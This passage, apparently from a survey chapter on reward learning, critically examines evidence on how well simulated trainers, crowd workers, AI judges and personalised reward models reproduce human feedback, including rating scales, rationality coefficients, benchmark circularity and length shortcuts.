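These gains are only indirect evidence that the simulated trainer was accurate. GUIDE adds the feedback to the game's own reward, so an agent could keep improving by finding treasure. Each agent had also already received ten minutes of human feedback. To isolate the simulated trainer's contribution, researchers could copy each agent at the ten-minute mark and train one copy with the simulated trainer, one with the person and one with the game's reward alone.

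### Predicting feedback from the trainer's face

Li and colleagues tried to reduce the trainer's work by predicting feedback from facial expressions. They filmed 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, as each trained a Mario agent for up to 15 minutes, and kept the data from 498. The agent learned only from key presses, with one key for praise and another for criticism. Some visitors were told that their expressions would also count, and some saw a leaderboard comparing their agent with their family's or friends' agents.

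The predictor was a neural network that received two seconds of video around each key press, but no information about the game, and guessed which key the person had pressed. The researchers tested it on people whose videos were not in the training data, using about 207,000 key presses in total. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common key, calculated from the share of praise in the researchers' random baseline.

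| Visitors in the study by Li and colleagues | Praise predicted correctly | Criticism predicted correctly | Overall accuracy | Always guessing the commoner key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 62% | 69% | 66% | 50% |
| Told that expressions count | 65% | 73% | 70% | 58% |
| Leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% | 52% |
| Both | 79% | 75% | 78% | 58% |

The network's accuracy was 66% to 78% over both keys. The researchers describe it as 62% to 79%, which is the range for praise alone. The faces clearly contain information about the feedback, and feedback was easier to predict from the faces of people who competed or knew that their expressions mattered. Predictability therefore depended partly on the instructions and the setting, even though every group judged the same game.

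Even with the network, a trainer still has to watch the agent and react. The network's task was also easier than a working system's would be, because its video came only from moments when people had pressed a key. A system running throughout the session would have to recognise when a smile has nothing to do with the agent, a problem the researchers mention.

Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from the predictions by replaying the recorded sessions and replacing each key press with the predicted one. In the first three groups, agents trained this way did only a little better than agents trained on random feedback. In the fourth, they scored about 10, compared with about 20 for agents trained on the actual sequence of praise and criticism. Both scores are low, since finishing a level earns 100 points.

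Agents trained on the original feedback did better in the long run than agents given only the correct signs (positive or negative), because the original feedback also varied in size. To handle delays, TAMER gave each action a weighted sum of the signals that might refer to it. When trainers moved on to complex behaviour and performance fell, only the agents with the weighted feedback recovered. A model that predicted the sign with 100% accuracy would therefore still have left out information the agent needed. Li and colleagues suggest predicting a numerical value instead.

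One unavoidable flaw in the simulation was that the predicted feedback never influenced which situations arose, because the recorded states came from agents that had learned from real key presses. An agent learning from predictions alone would make different mistakes, and its trainer might react to them differently.

### People compared with scripted teachers

Researchers often test their methods on scripted teachers instead of people. Karalus and Lindner first trained an agent to play each game well, then used its policy to generate feedback for a new agent. They could adjust how often this teacher gave feedback and how much of it was random. These settings imitate a distracted or careless person. But when one setting controls how often the teacher gives any feedback, silence is equally likely after good and bad actions, so the new agent can't learn anything from it. A scripted teacher can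 reproduce a reward-focused strategy only if its programmer gives it different rates for praise and criticism.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared people with a scripted teacher. People judged which of two clips, each one or two seconds long, showed better behaviour. Most were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description. The scripted teacher always chose the clip with the higher true reward. The researchers trained a reward model on the answers and an agent on the reward model, then measured the true reward the agent earned.

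Experiments on simulated robots compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 or 1,400 scripted ones. Human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, depending on the task.

A modest error rate could explain a difference of this size. A yes-or-no answer that is always right carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely. If it is wrong at random with probability $e$, it carries

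$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits, which is 0.5 when $e$ is 11%. People who chose the wrong clip about one time in nine would thus provide half as much information per answer. This is only a rough guide, since real errors are concentrated on close pairs and an agent's performance isn't proportional to the information it receives.

Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human answers on Atari games, and these often worked about as well as 40% fewer scripted answers. They offer three possible reasons: mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same agent, and the uneven pace of work. If contractors answer many questions in a short period and few in the next, most of the labels describe the agent at one stage of its training. This problem would arise even if every answer were correct.

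People's feedback sometimes trained agents better than the scripted teacher's did. In a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. This helped it learn to walk, and agents trained on human answers earned more true reward than those trained on the scripted teacher's. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, while the game gives points only for passing. A reward model that copied these judgements faithfully would agree with the official score less often than one that copied the scripted teacher, but it would be more useful for training.

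Each result for human feedback came from a single training run, while the results for scripted feedback were averages over five runs for rob tasks and three for Atari. The difference between human and scripted feedback on any one task could therefore be partly chance. The results also measure the agents' performance rather than how accurately the reward model predicted held-out answers, so they can't show whether people's choices were harder to predict.

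The timing of feedback mattered even with a perfect scripted teacher. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training, some agents learned to avoid losing points in the tennis-like game Pong but didn't try to score, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. GUIDE's simulated trainer could have a similar weakness, since it stops learning from the person after ten minutes.

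### Personal rating scales

People's rating scales can differ widely. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked eight people to rate clips of simulated robots. Seven rated Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target and stay there, and six rated Hopper, a robot that hops on one leg. Participants could choose how many rating levels to use, add a lower level if they later saw something worse, and skip clips they were unsure about.

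Trainers used between 4 and 12 rating levels, and some gave a particular rating to only one clip. They often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same environment reward, which a program with fixed thresholds would not do. Either random inconsistency or stable preferences could explain this. The instructions for Reacher, for example, asked people to prefer slow, controlled movements. Showing each person some clips twice would help distinguish these explanations.

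The researchers' method, called R4, relies on the order of the ratings rather than the distances between them. In each training step it draws one clip from every rating level, ranks the clips by the reward model's scores, and compares the ranks with the ratings:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{rank}_i - \text{rating}_i\big)^2$$

If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$. The real method uses a smoothed version of ranking, because training needs a loss that changes gradually. The loss doesn't depend on whether the person thinks the step from 0 to 1 is larger than the step from 1 to 2.

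Random rating errors don't prevent this method from finding the right order, provided that better clips still get higher ratings on average. Systematic changes in how the trainer rates clips can prevent it. If a trainer becomes stricter as the agent improves, a good late clip may get a lower rating than a mediocre early one, and the method will learn the wrong order.

For each participant, Kharyal and colleagues trained reward models on 100 ratings and then trained agents on those models. In Reacher, agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones. The choice of method had a clearer effect. With the same human ratings, R4 had an average return of −27.7, while an older method that pulls all clips with the same rating towards the same score had −44.6. Higher returns are better, and zero would be close to perfect in Reacher. In Hopper, R4 reached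 1,410 and the older method 724.

The gap between people and program may be small partly because the study removed several sources of drift in the ratings. Participants practised first, so they knew the range of behaviour before they began. They also rated a fixed collection of recorded clips instead of an agent that was learning from their feedback, so they had little reason to change their standards. With only eight participants, the study provides little evidence of how much people in general differ.

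### Six forms of feedback under the same noise

Researchers disagree about which form of feedback is best. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them. Kharyal and colleagues prefer ratings, since a comparison provides at most one bit of information and requires someone to watch two clips. A rating with ten equally common levels can provide 3.3 bits from one clip, if the person uses the scale consistently.

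Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six forms in ten simulated environments, with programs in place of people:

- **Ratings** scored a clip from 1 to 10.
- **Comparisons** picked the better of two clips.
- **Demonstrations** showed expert behaviour.
- **Corrections** replaced a clip with a better one.
- **Descriptions** gave a value to a group of similar states and actions.
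- **Descriptive preferences** compared two such groups.

For each form of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model and measured the correlation between its scores and the true reward on separate validation data. In the robot-walking environments, the correlation was high for most forms but lower for demonstrations and corrections, which depend on an expert agent's behaviour instead of coming directly from the true reward. For demonstrations, the reward model was trained to compare expert behaviour with random behaviour. This trains it to separate very good behaviour from very bad, but provides few examples of how to rank anything in between.

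Metz and colleagues then added noise. For comparisons, they added it to the underlying rewards before choosing the winner, so most wrong labels were for pairs of similar quality. In the two environments they show, a simulated running robot and a simulated walking robot, the correlation fell considerably for ratings and comparisons as noise increased, and fell less for descriptions. For demonstrations, it was low from the start and changed little.

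These results suggest what each form of feedback can teach a model, but they probably overstate how well some forms work. The program divided its rating scale into equal intervals and applied them consistently, whereas the participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study chose their own levels and could extend the scale as they went. The test could therefore hardly show the main advantage of comparisons, which is that they need no shared scale. The program also left out pairs of clips with nearly equal rewards, which removed the hardest comparisons. Descriptions did well, but a person would have to assign an accurate number to a whole cluster of states, and the researchers acknowledge that collecting such feedback from people is difficult.

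Reward models that correlated better with the true reward didn't reliably produce better agents. In the Humanoid environment, some agents came close to expert performance even though the correlation was low. In Ant, the correlation was high but the agents' performance was disappointing.

### Fitting a rationality coefficient

People may be careful when comparing clips and clumsy when demonstrating a task with a joystick. A model that learns from both has to decide how far to trust each. Many researchers do this with a rationality coefficient, $\beta$, which extends the Bradley–Terry model:

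$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the better option more reliably. If A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, the probability of choosing A is 62% for $\beta = 0.5$, 73% for $\beta = 1$ and 88% for $\beta = 2$. Similar formulas treat demonstrations as a series of choices between actions, and emergency stops as a choice of when to halt a robot.

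If a reward model learns only from comparisons and its scores can take any size, the coefficient $\beta$ does not affect its rankings, because doubling $\beta$ and halving all the scores gives the same probabilities. $\beta$ matters when something else fixes the scale of the reward, or when one reward model learns from several forms of feedback. In the second case, setting $\beta$ higher for comparisons than for demonstrations gives comparisons more weight where the two conflict.

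Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, propose measuring the rationality level $\beta$ separately for each form of feedback. They ask a person to give feedback as if a known goal were their own, then find the value of $\beta$ that makes the person's answers most probable. In their experiments, they fitted $\beta$ to 20 answers, five for each of four known goals, and used the fitted value to learn an unknown goal from five more answers.

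In simulated grid worlds with noisy feedback, the fitted value worked almost as well as the true one. When the simulated person made many mistakes, it worked much better than the common default of 1. The researchers measured the reward lost by acting on the inferred goal, so the results don't translate directly into pairwise accuracy.

Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose A is 2 points better than B and the person's $\beta$ is 0.5. The person will choose B by mistake 27% of the time. If the model assumes that $\beta$ is 5, it puts the probability of this mistake at about 1 in 22,000. One wrong answer then makes the true reward look about 6,000 times less likely than it should, and the model may settle on a wrong reward that fits the mistake. If the model assumes too low a $\beta$, it learns more slowly from a careful person, but each correct answer still counts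 in favour of the true reward.

A single coefficient, $\beta$, can't describe systematic patterns such as a reward-focused trainer's silence or praise that fades as the agent improves. Ghosal and colleagues nevertheless report that fitting $\beta$ helped even when people's behaviour departed systematically from the model, in simulation and in a study with real people. A low fitted $\beta$ doesn't explain these patterns, but it keeps the model from being overconfident about feedback that doesn't fit it.

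The most informative form of feedback also depends on the trainer. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative when $\beta$ was high and comparisons were more informative when it was low, even if $\beta$ was the same for both forms. Developers who always start with demonstrations and then refine the reward model with comparisons may therefore collect the less informative form first when their trainers make many mistakes.

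## Labels from crowd workers, experts and AI judges

A trainer who watches an agent often also decides what counts as good behaviour. Developers of language models, however, usually collect labels from one group, such as contractors, and hope the reward model will also predict the judgements of another, such as users, experts or the developers themselves. How well the model's accuracy on one group's labels carries over to another's depends on how much the groups have in common.

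### From one group of people to another

OpenAI found that InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of labellers included in training with 72.4% accuracy, compared with 69.6% for labellers left out. Guessing gives 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over chance.

The test covered only one team of about 40 contractors. OpenAI had screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful outputs.

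Customers wrote most of the prompts, so labellers had to infer what each customer wanted, and they skipped requests that were too unclear. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labellers and the researchers.

They also tested the finished chatbot, InstructGPT. People who had supplied no training data preferred it to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the original labellers did. This is weaker evidence of fidelity, because people who disagree on close comparisons can still all prefer a much better chatbot.

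In their study of an AI assistant, Bai and colleagues found that crowd workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. The reward model was trained on the workers' judgements, but it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did.

A model can agree with a researcher more often than a single worker does because training averages over many workers' labels, which partly cancels their individual quirks. Suppose that on every pair, 75.5% of the workers and 75.5% of the researchers prefer the same reply. One worker and one researcher will then agree 63% of the time. A model that picks the popular reply on 80% of pairs will agree with a researcher 65% of the time, and one that always picks it will agree 75.5% of the time.

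Averaging does not remove differences between the groups, though. Suppose both groups split 80–20 on every pair, but on a fifth of the pairs most workers prefer one reply and most researchers prefer the other. On those pairs, workers might like a reply for its web links, while researchers know the links don't work. The table compares one worker with a model that always predicts the workers' majority choice.

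| Pairs | One worker matches a researcher | Model matches a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Majorities agree (80% of pairs) | 68% | 80% |
| Majorities differ (20% of pairs) | 32% | 20% |
| All pairs | 61% | 68% |

The model agrees with researchers more often than crowd workers do overall, but less often on the pairs where the workers' standards are the problem. A slight lead over crowd workers is therefore not evidence that a reward model has learned the researchers' standards. In the assistant study, the lead could also be due to chance, since the test had only about 320 comparisons.

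### Choosing which labels to keep

Developers can try to bring the labels closer to their own judgement by discarding some of them. In the summarisation study, Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out low-confidence labels and labels from workers who often disagreed with the researchers, but this didn't help.

A simple tally shows why keeping poor labels can be worthwhile. Suppose half the labels come from careful workers, who choose wrongly 20% of the time, and half from careless ones, who choose wrongly 30% of the time. Count each label as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A careful label then adds 0.6 to the total on average and a careless one adds 0.4. The variances are $1-0.6^2 = 0.64$ and $1-0.4^2 = 0.84$. The total is more likely to favour the right output when the squared average is large compared with the variance:

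$$\text{careful only: } \frac{0.6^2}{0.64} \approx 0.56 \qquad\qquad \text{both: } \frac{(0.6+0.4)^2}{0.64+0.84} \approx 0.68$$

Keeping the careless labels helps as much as buying 20% more careful ones. They do harm only when the careless workers are wrong more than about a third of the time. This assumes their mistakes are random. If the careless workers all favour long answers, extra labels from them will reinforce the bias.

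Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied comparisons instead of workers, using the part of the summarisation data in which several people had judged the same pair. On one pair of summaries about a road trip, 22 people split 11 to 11. On another, about dating a married man, all 22 chose the same summary. Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each, one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels and one drawn at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

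The training set with a spread of agreement gave the most accurate model, and the low-agreement set gave clearly the worst, because a label on an evenly split pair is close to random. People tend to agree when one summary is obviously worse, perhaps because it is ungrammatical, so a model trained only on high-agreement pairs may never learn to weigh subtler faults.

This is weak evidence for deliberately balancing the levels of agreement. The researchers note that their random set was very similar to the balanced one. The test set was also random, so it probably resembled those two training sets more than the others.

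The models' scores also reflected different aspects of quality. Gooding and Mansoor compared these scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using Kendall correlation. The table shows the correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training set used by Gooding and Mansoor | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
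| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The model that best predicted the labellers' choices was much worse than two of the others at matching experts on factual consistency. The random set had the highest average across the four qualities, at 0.63, compared with 0.57 for both the balanced and high-agreement sets. A developer who cared most about factual errors but looked only at accuracy on the labellers' comparisons would have chosen the wrong model.

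### The case for careful labels

Earlier research gives some reason to prefer experts. Gooding and Mansoor cite studies in which crowd workers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with those of experts. They add that even experts need to meet to settle their differences before their ratings are reliable.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, offers a stronger argument for careful labelling. It cites results on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, a public test of reward models. Models with 70 billion parameters scored no more than 60% after training on any of three older datasets, including Anthropic's crowd-worker comparisons. A similar model trained on HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA had collected with more care, scored above 80%.

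Careful labelling is only one possible explanation, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers. RewardBench also measures agreement with its own labels rather than fidelity to the original labellers. It marks one answer in each pair as better, for instance because one piece of code works and the other doesn't. A perfectly faithful model of Anthropic's crowd workers could therefore get a low score if the workers would have chosen differently.

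For their own comparisons, Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair on a scale from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". They kept the three most similar judgements, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart or averaged to no preference. This raised weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement, from 0.49 to 0.88, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

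Keeping the three most similar answers would raise agreement even if everyone answered at random, so the 0.88 doesn't mean that people agreed this well. The filter also removes pairs on which people really differ, and this inflates the reward model's measured accuracy unless developers test it on unfiltered labels.

### Choices, grades and ratings

The form of the label also matters, since a binary choice doesn't record how strong the preference was. Meta asked labellers for four grades of preference when it built Llama 3, but then merged the top two and discarded the comparisons with weaker grades. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, criticise this as a waste of information and propose turning each grade into a number $z$ between 0 and 1. The loss becomes

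$$L = -z\,\log\sigma(r_1-r_2) - (1-z)\,\log\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

A label of 1 means the first answer is better, 0 means the second is better, and 0.5 means they are equally good. If the labels are only 0 and 1, the loss is the usual one for comparisons.

The method assumes that the labels for a pair average out to the share of people who prefer the first answer. Suppose that share is 80%. With binary labels, 80% of labellers give a 1 and the rest a 0, so the variance is 0.16. If labellers can also choose a tie, 60% could give a 1 and 40% a 0.5. The average is still 0.8, but the variance drops to 0.06. If there were also an option worth exactly 0.8, everyone could choose it and the variance would be zero. With lower variance, each label gives a more precise estimate of what people prefer, so the model should need fewer labels.

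Liu and colleagues tested this with simulated labels. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" share for each comparison, and a program drew labels with two, three or five levels. They then trained two small models on each kind of label. The table gives the models' accuracy on held-out data and on RewardBench.

| Labels in the test by Liu and colleagues | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
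|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |

Finer labels made almost no difference on held-out data but added three to four points on RewardBench. Most of that gain came from adding a third level, for ties. However, RewardBench accuracy showed no steady trend when the share of ties varied from 0 to 75% and the number of comparisons stayed fixed.

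The program was designed to meet the assumption about averages, but people may not meet it. One labeller may say "slightly better" when 60% of people would agree, and another when 90% would. The researchers suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer, but labellers would then have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own. The kappa of 0.49 in NVIDIA's raw data suggests that people use grades of preference quite differently.

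Wang and colleagues asked human labellers to rate each of two answers on a five-point scale and then say which was better and by how much. The strength of preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so the comparisons captured differences that the rating scale was too coarse to record. The correlation might have been lower if different people had done the two tasks, since someone who has just rated one answer higher is likely to prefer it.

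The researchers trained reward models with 70 billion parameters in several ways, including with a new loss. This loss multiplies the usual comparison loss by the strength of preference, from 1 to 3, so a "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" ones.

| Training method in the test by Wang and colleagues | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
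| Comparisons, loss with a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

RewardBench has 2,985 tasks, so a score of 93 has a margin of error of about one point, and probably more because the score averages four categories of unequal size. Training on ratings scored 0.3 points higher than training on comparisons alone with the best loss, a difference too small to show that either kind of label is better. But training on comparisons scored 1.2 points higher when the loss accounted for the strength of preference, which fits the argument for graded labels.

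If the loss is multiplied by preference strength, the model no longer predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Suppose 69% of people think one answer is "better" (strength 2) and 31% think the other is "slightly better" (strength 1). The loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of $2 \times 0.69/(2 \times 0.69 + 0.31) \approx 82\%$ for the first answer, instead of 69%. This may be useful to a developer who wants strong preferences to count for more.

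More detailed labels don't always help. Wang and colleagues also collected written reasons for each preference and trained a model to write a reason before giving its verdict. It scored 88.1, while a model trained the same way to give only the verdict scored 90.0.

### Labels from AI judges

Developers can also use another language model to rate or compare outputs. An AI judge is cheaper than a person and can label the same input the same way every time. Its labels are therefore easier to predict than people's, and a reward model's high accuracy on them may reflect only this consistency.

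A reward model can score higher than another when each is tested on its own kind of label, yet be worse at predicting people's choices. Suppose people split 80–20 on every pair, and an AI judge that always gives the same answer for a given pair picks the popular output on 83% of pairs. The judge matches a randomly chosen person 70% of the time. If a reward model trained on the judge's labels reproduces 95% of them and its errors are random, it matches a person 68% of the time. A second reward model, trained on human labels, picks the popular output on 90% of pairs and so matches a person 74% of the time. When each model is tested on its own kind of label, the first scores 95% and the second 74%.

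The amount of data could change which source works better. AI labels contain less random variation, so a model may learn more from a small number of them than from the same number of human labels. But in this example, a model that copies the judge perfectly can match people only 70% of the time, however many AI labels it is trained on, while a model trained on human labels can keep improving until it matches them 80% of the time. To compare the sources fairly, researchers would train the same network on human and AI labels for the same pairs, repeat this with several amounts of data, and test every version on human choices. They should also compare datasets of equal cost, since one human label may cost as much as many AI labels.

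AI judges can change their verdicts when answers are reordered. Wang and colleagues' labellers chose the second answer 5.1 percentage points more often than the first, which may be partly because stronger models wrote more of the second answers. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 results in which order had a much larger effect on judges based on GPT-4 and Claude. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked newer judges to rank long research reports, and shuffling the reports changed the judges' accuracy by up to 7 points.

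The form of the question mattered far more for these judges than it did for NVIDIA's labellers. When a judge scored each report separately, its accuracy on pairs was about 25 percentage points lower than when it compared them directly. Qwen3-Instruct's accuracy fell from 81% to 52.5%. Separate scores tended to cluster at 80 and 85, which produced many ties. Collecting AI labels as separate scores may therefore lose most of the information a judge could provide.

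### Testing AI judges on AI labels

The same benchmark also illustrates the problem of circularity. If an AI model supplies the correct answers to a test, other models may score well because they resemble that model rather than because they judge as people would.

The researchers collected reports that AI agents had written after searching the web. Two AI models, Gemini-2.5-Pro and o3-mini, scored them with rubrics, which are lists of points that a good report should cover. The researchers grouped reports of similar length on the same question into sets of two, three or four, and treated the highest-scoring report in each set as the correct choice. For some questions, a third model, K2-Thinking, also scored the reports, and the researchers kept only the sets on which it agreed with o3-mini. PhD holders and PhD students checked the results. The final test has 331 sets, 160 of which are pairs.

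Liu and colleagues defend the test by pointing out that neither main labelling model is among the 19 models they evaluated and that people verified the labels. They add that conventional reward models, which are unrelated to the labelling models, keep a consistent ranking across different parts of the test. They also disclose that GPT-4.1, one of the evaluated models, had helped score some reports at an early stage.

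The results still give some reason for concern. The table shows how often five of the evaluated models found the best report. Besides GPT-4.1, two of them belong to the same families as models used in the labelling.

| Judge in the test by Liu and colleagues | Connection with the labels | Best of two | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Scored some reports | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Same family as K2-Thinking | 87.5% | 79.7% |
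| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Same family as Gemini-2.5-Pro | 81.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | None reported | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None reported | 80.0% | 62.3% |

A connected model has the highest score in each column, and the three connected models have the top three scores on pairs. Circularity is one possible explanation, but GPT-4.1 did poorly on sets of three, where a general advantage from helping with the labels should also have appeared. With 160 pairs, chance could also explain Gemini's lead over Qwen, though it is less likely to explain GPT-4.1's lead of more than ten points.

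Human verification doesn't fully solve the problem, because the researchers removed sets on which people completely disagreed with the AI labels. If an AI labeller agrees with people on 80% of the original pairs and the researchers discard the rest, a judge that copies the labeller exactly will score 100% instead of 80%. Removing the disagreements makes the labels more accurate, but the test can then no longer detect errors that the judge shares with the labeller.

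The experts often disagreed with one another too. Three of them ranked each set independently, and their agreement rose from 63% to about 85% after discussion. These figures aren't comparable with the 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowd workers and researchers, because some sets contained three or four reports, which are less likely to be ranked identically by chance. Testing the judges against the experts' initial rankings, including those for discarded sets, would show more directly how well AI judges predict experts.

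Even if the labels were correct, the accuracy figures would measure agreement with the rubric. In a sample of 52 wrong judgements, Liu and colleagues attributed 63.5% to judges that assessed qualities outside the rubric. One question was how reinforcement learning compares with distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. The rubric gave most weight to explaining why distillation works better for small models, so the report that explained this won. Three AI judges preferred the other report for its newer sources and concrete results, and a reader who wanted recent evidence might have agreed.

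Other mistakes were unambiguous. Two reports on Chinese cinema correctly gave a film's earnings as 154.46 *yi* yuan. One *yi* is 100 million, but two judges read it as a billion and concluded that the winning report had invented the figure. More labels from the same judge wouldn't help, because it would probably repeat the mistake. Most errors of this kind came from one model, Qwen3, so combining judges from different model families could remove many of these errors. It wouldn't help when all the judges depart from the rubric.

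### Models of individual people

All these methods give a response the same score for everyone, even where people's tastes consistently differ. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models predict what individuals want.

The test contains 2,830 questions from different users about art, lifestyle and society. An existing dataset supplied each user's earlier questions and a rubric of about five things the user wanted from an answer. Google's language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. Human annotators checked the answers, but the users never chose between them, so accuracy is measured against the rubric's account of what each user wanted.

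Gemini-3-Flash had the best result in any subject, 75.9%. It reached 98% to 99% when the researchers also gave it the user's rubric. Ma and colleagues conclude that the labels are clear and that today's models can't work out what individuals want.

In the main test, however, the models received no information about the user, so the lower figure measures how often general taste happens to match a personal rubric, not personalisation. In one example, part of the rubric concerned how to communicate with a supervisor, and the preferred answer gave advice that would suit almost anyone. Annotators also rated the preferred answers slightly more helpful in general, at about 4.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. Writing style gave some clues too, since a simple classifier using only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" reached 61% to 65%.

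The near-perfect score is partly circular. The same model had written one answer in each pair to follow the rubric and the other to avoid it, so telling them apart should have been easy. Even a perfect model would probably score lower with real users, because people don't always repeat their own choices.

The researchers then gave the reward models information about each user. Adding the user's earlier questions directly to the prompt reduced accuracy, probably because the reward models had never been trained on such input. Training a separate model to predict the rubric from those questions, then giving the reward models its prediction, worked better.

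A written summary of the user improved 12 of 15 results for several kinds of personalised reward model trained on Chatbot Arena data with an 8-billion-parameter network. With a 3-billion-parameter network, the effect was mixed. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model of that smaller size reached 69% to 71% without the summary, more than any 8-billion-parameter model reached with it in the same subject, so the choice of network mattered more than the information about the user.

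Finally, Ma and colleagues tested whether accuracy on their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small chatbot and, separately, to train that chatbot by reinforcement learning. Another language model scored the results against the users' rubrics. The Spearman correlation between the reward models' accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

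The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts practical performance. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The most accurate reward model came first in both tests, but the least accurate, InternLM2-1.8B, came second in both. The researchers argue that their rankings are robust because they measured each model's accuracy on hundreds of comparisons. That makes the accuracy figures more precise, but showing whether accuracy predicts usefulness would require testing more reward models.

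## Accuracy on kinds of cases missing from the training data

A reward model may have to score new kinds of output even when the people judging them stay the same. A model trained on chat replies might be used on code, or on replies from a chatbot that writes far better than the one whose replies it was trained on. Accuracy on a random held-out sample is a poor guide to accuracy on these new outputs. The sample comes from the same source as the training data, so a coincidental pattern learned in training will also raise accuracy on the sample, even if it doesn't hold for the new outputs.

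### Right for the wrong reason

If the longer answer wins 65% of training pairs, a reward model that only counts words will score about 65% on held-out pairs from the same source, but 0% on pairs built so that the shorter answer is always better. Researchers call a feature like length a shortcut because it predicts people's choices in the data but isn't what makes one output better than another.

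On news articles, always choosing the longer summary matched labellers' choices nearly as often as the summarisation study's reward model did (62.4% of the time, compared with 66.5%).

Most reward models rely partly on shortcuts, such as favouring longer answers, and partly on the qualities that make an answer better. If the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs, and a model gets 90% of those right but only 35% of the others, its accuracy on a random sample is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 35%, or about 71%. A second model that gets 71% right whichever answer is longer would have the same accuracy on that sample. On a test set where the shorter answer is better half the time, the first model drops to 62.5% and the second stays at 71%. Testers can detect this difference without collecting new labels by reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer is better and pairs where the shorter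 one is.

Training doesn't remove a shortcut such as favouring longer answers, because it improves predictions on the training data. Suppose the content of two answers favours the shorter one by odds of 3 to 2, but longer answers win by 65 to 35 overall. If the two clues are independent, the combined odds for the shorter answer are 3 × 35 to 2 × 65, a probability of about 45%, so the best prediction is that people will choose the longer answer. If the model is then used where length has nothing to do with quality, the correct probability for the shorter answer is 60%, but the model still favours the longer one.

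Test sets can also contain shortcuts. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) points out that in the maths section of RewardBench, the preferred answer often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the word "Answer". A reward model that favours boxed results can score well on this section without checking any maths.

A larger problem with tests of video reward models is that a rule can score well on them without looking at the videos. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026), from the University of Washington and Meta, tried such a rule on three public tests made of human choices between AI-generated videos. The rule checks only which two generators made the pair, and picks the one that won more often in the rest of the data. It matched 74% to 78% of people's choices. On each test it beat VideoReward, the reward model with the best average in the study's own experiments.

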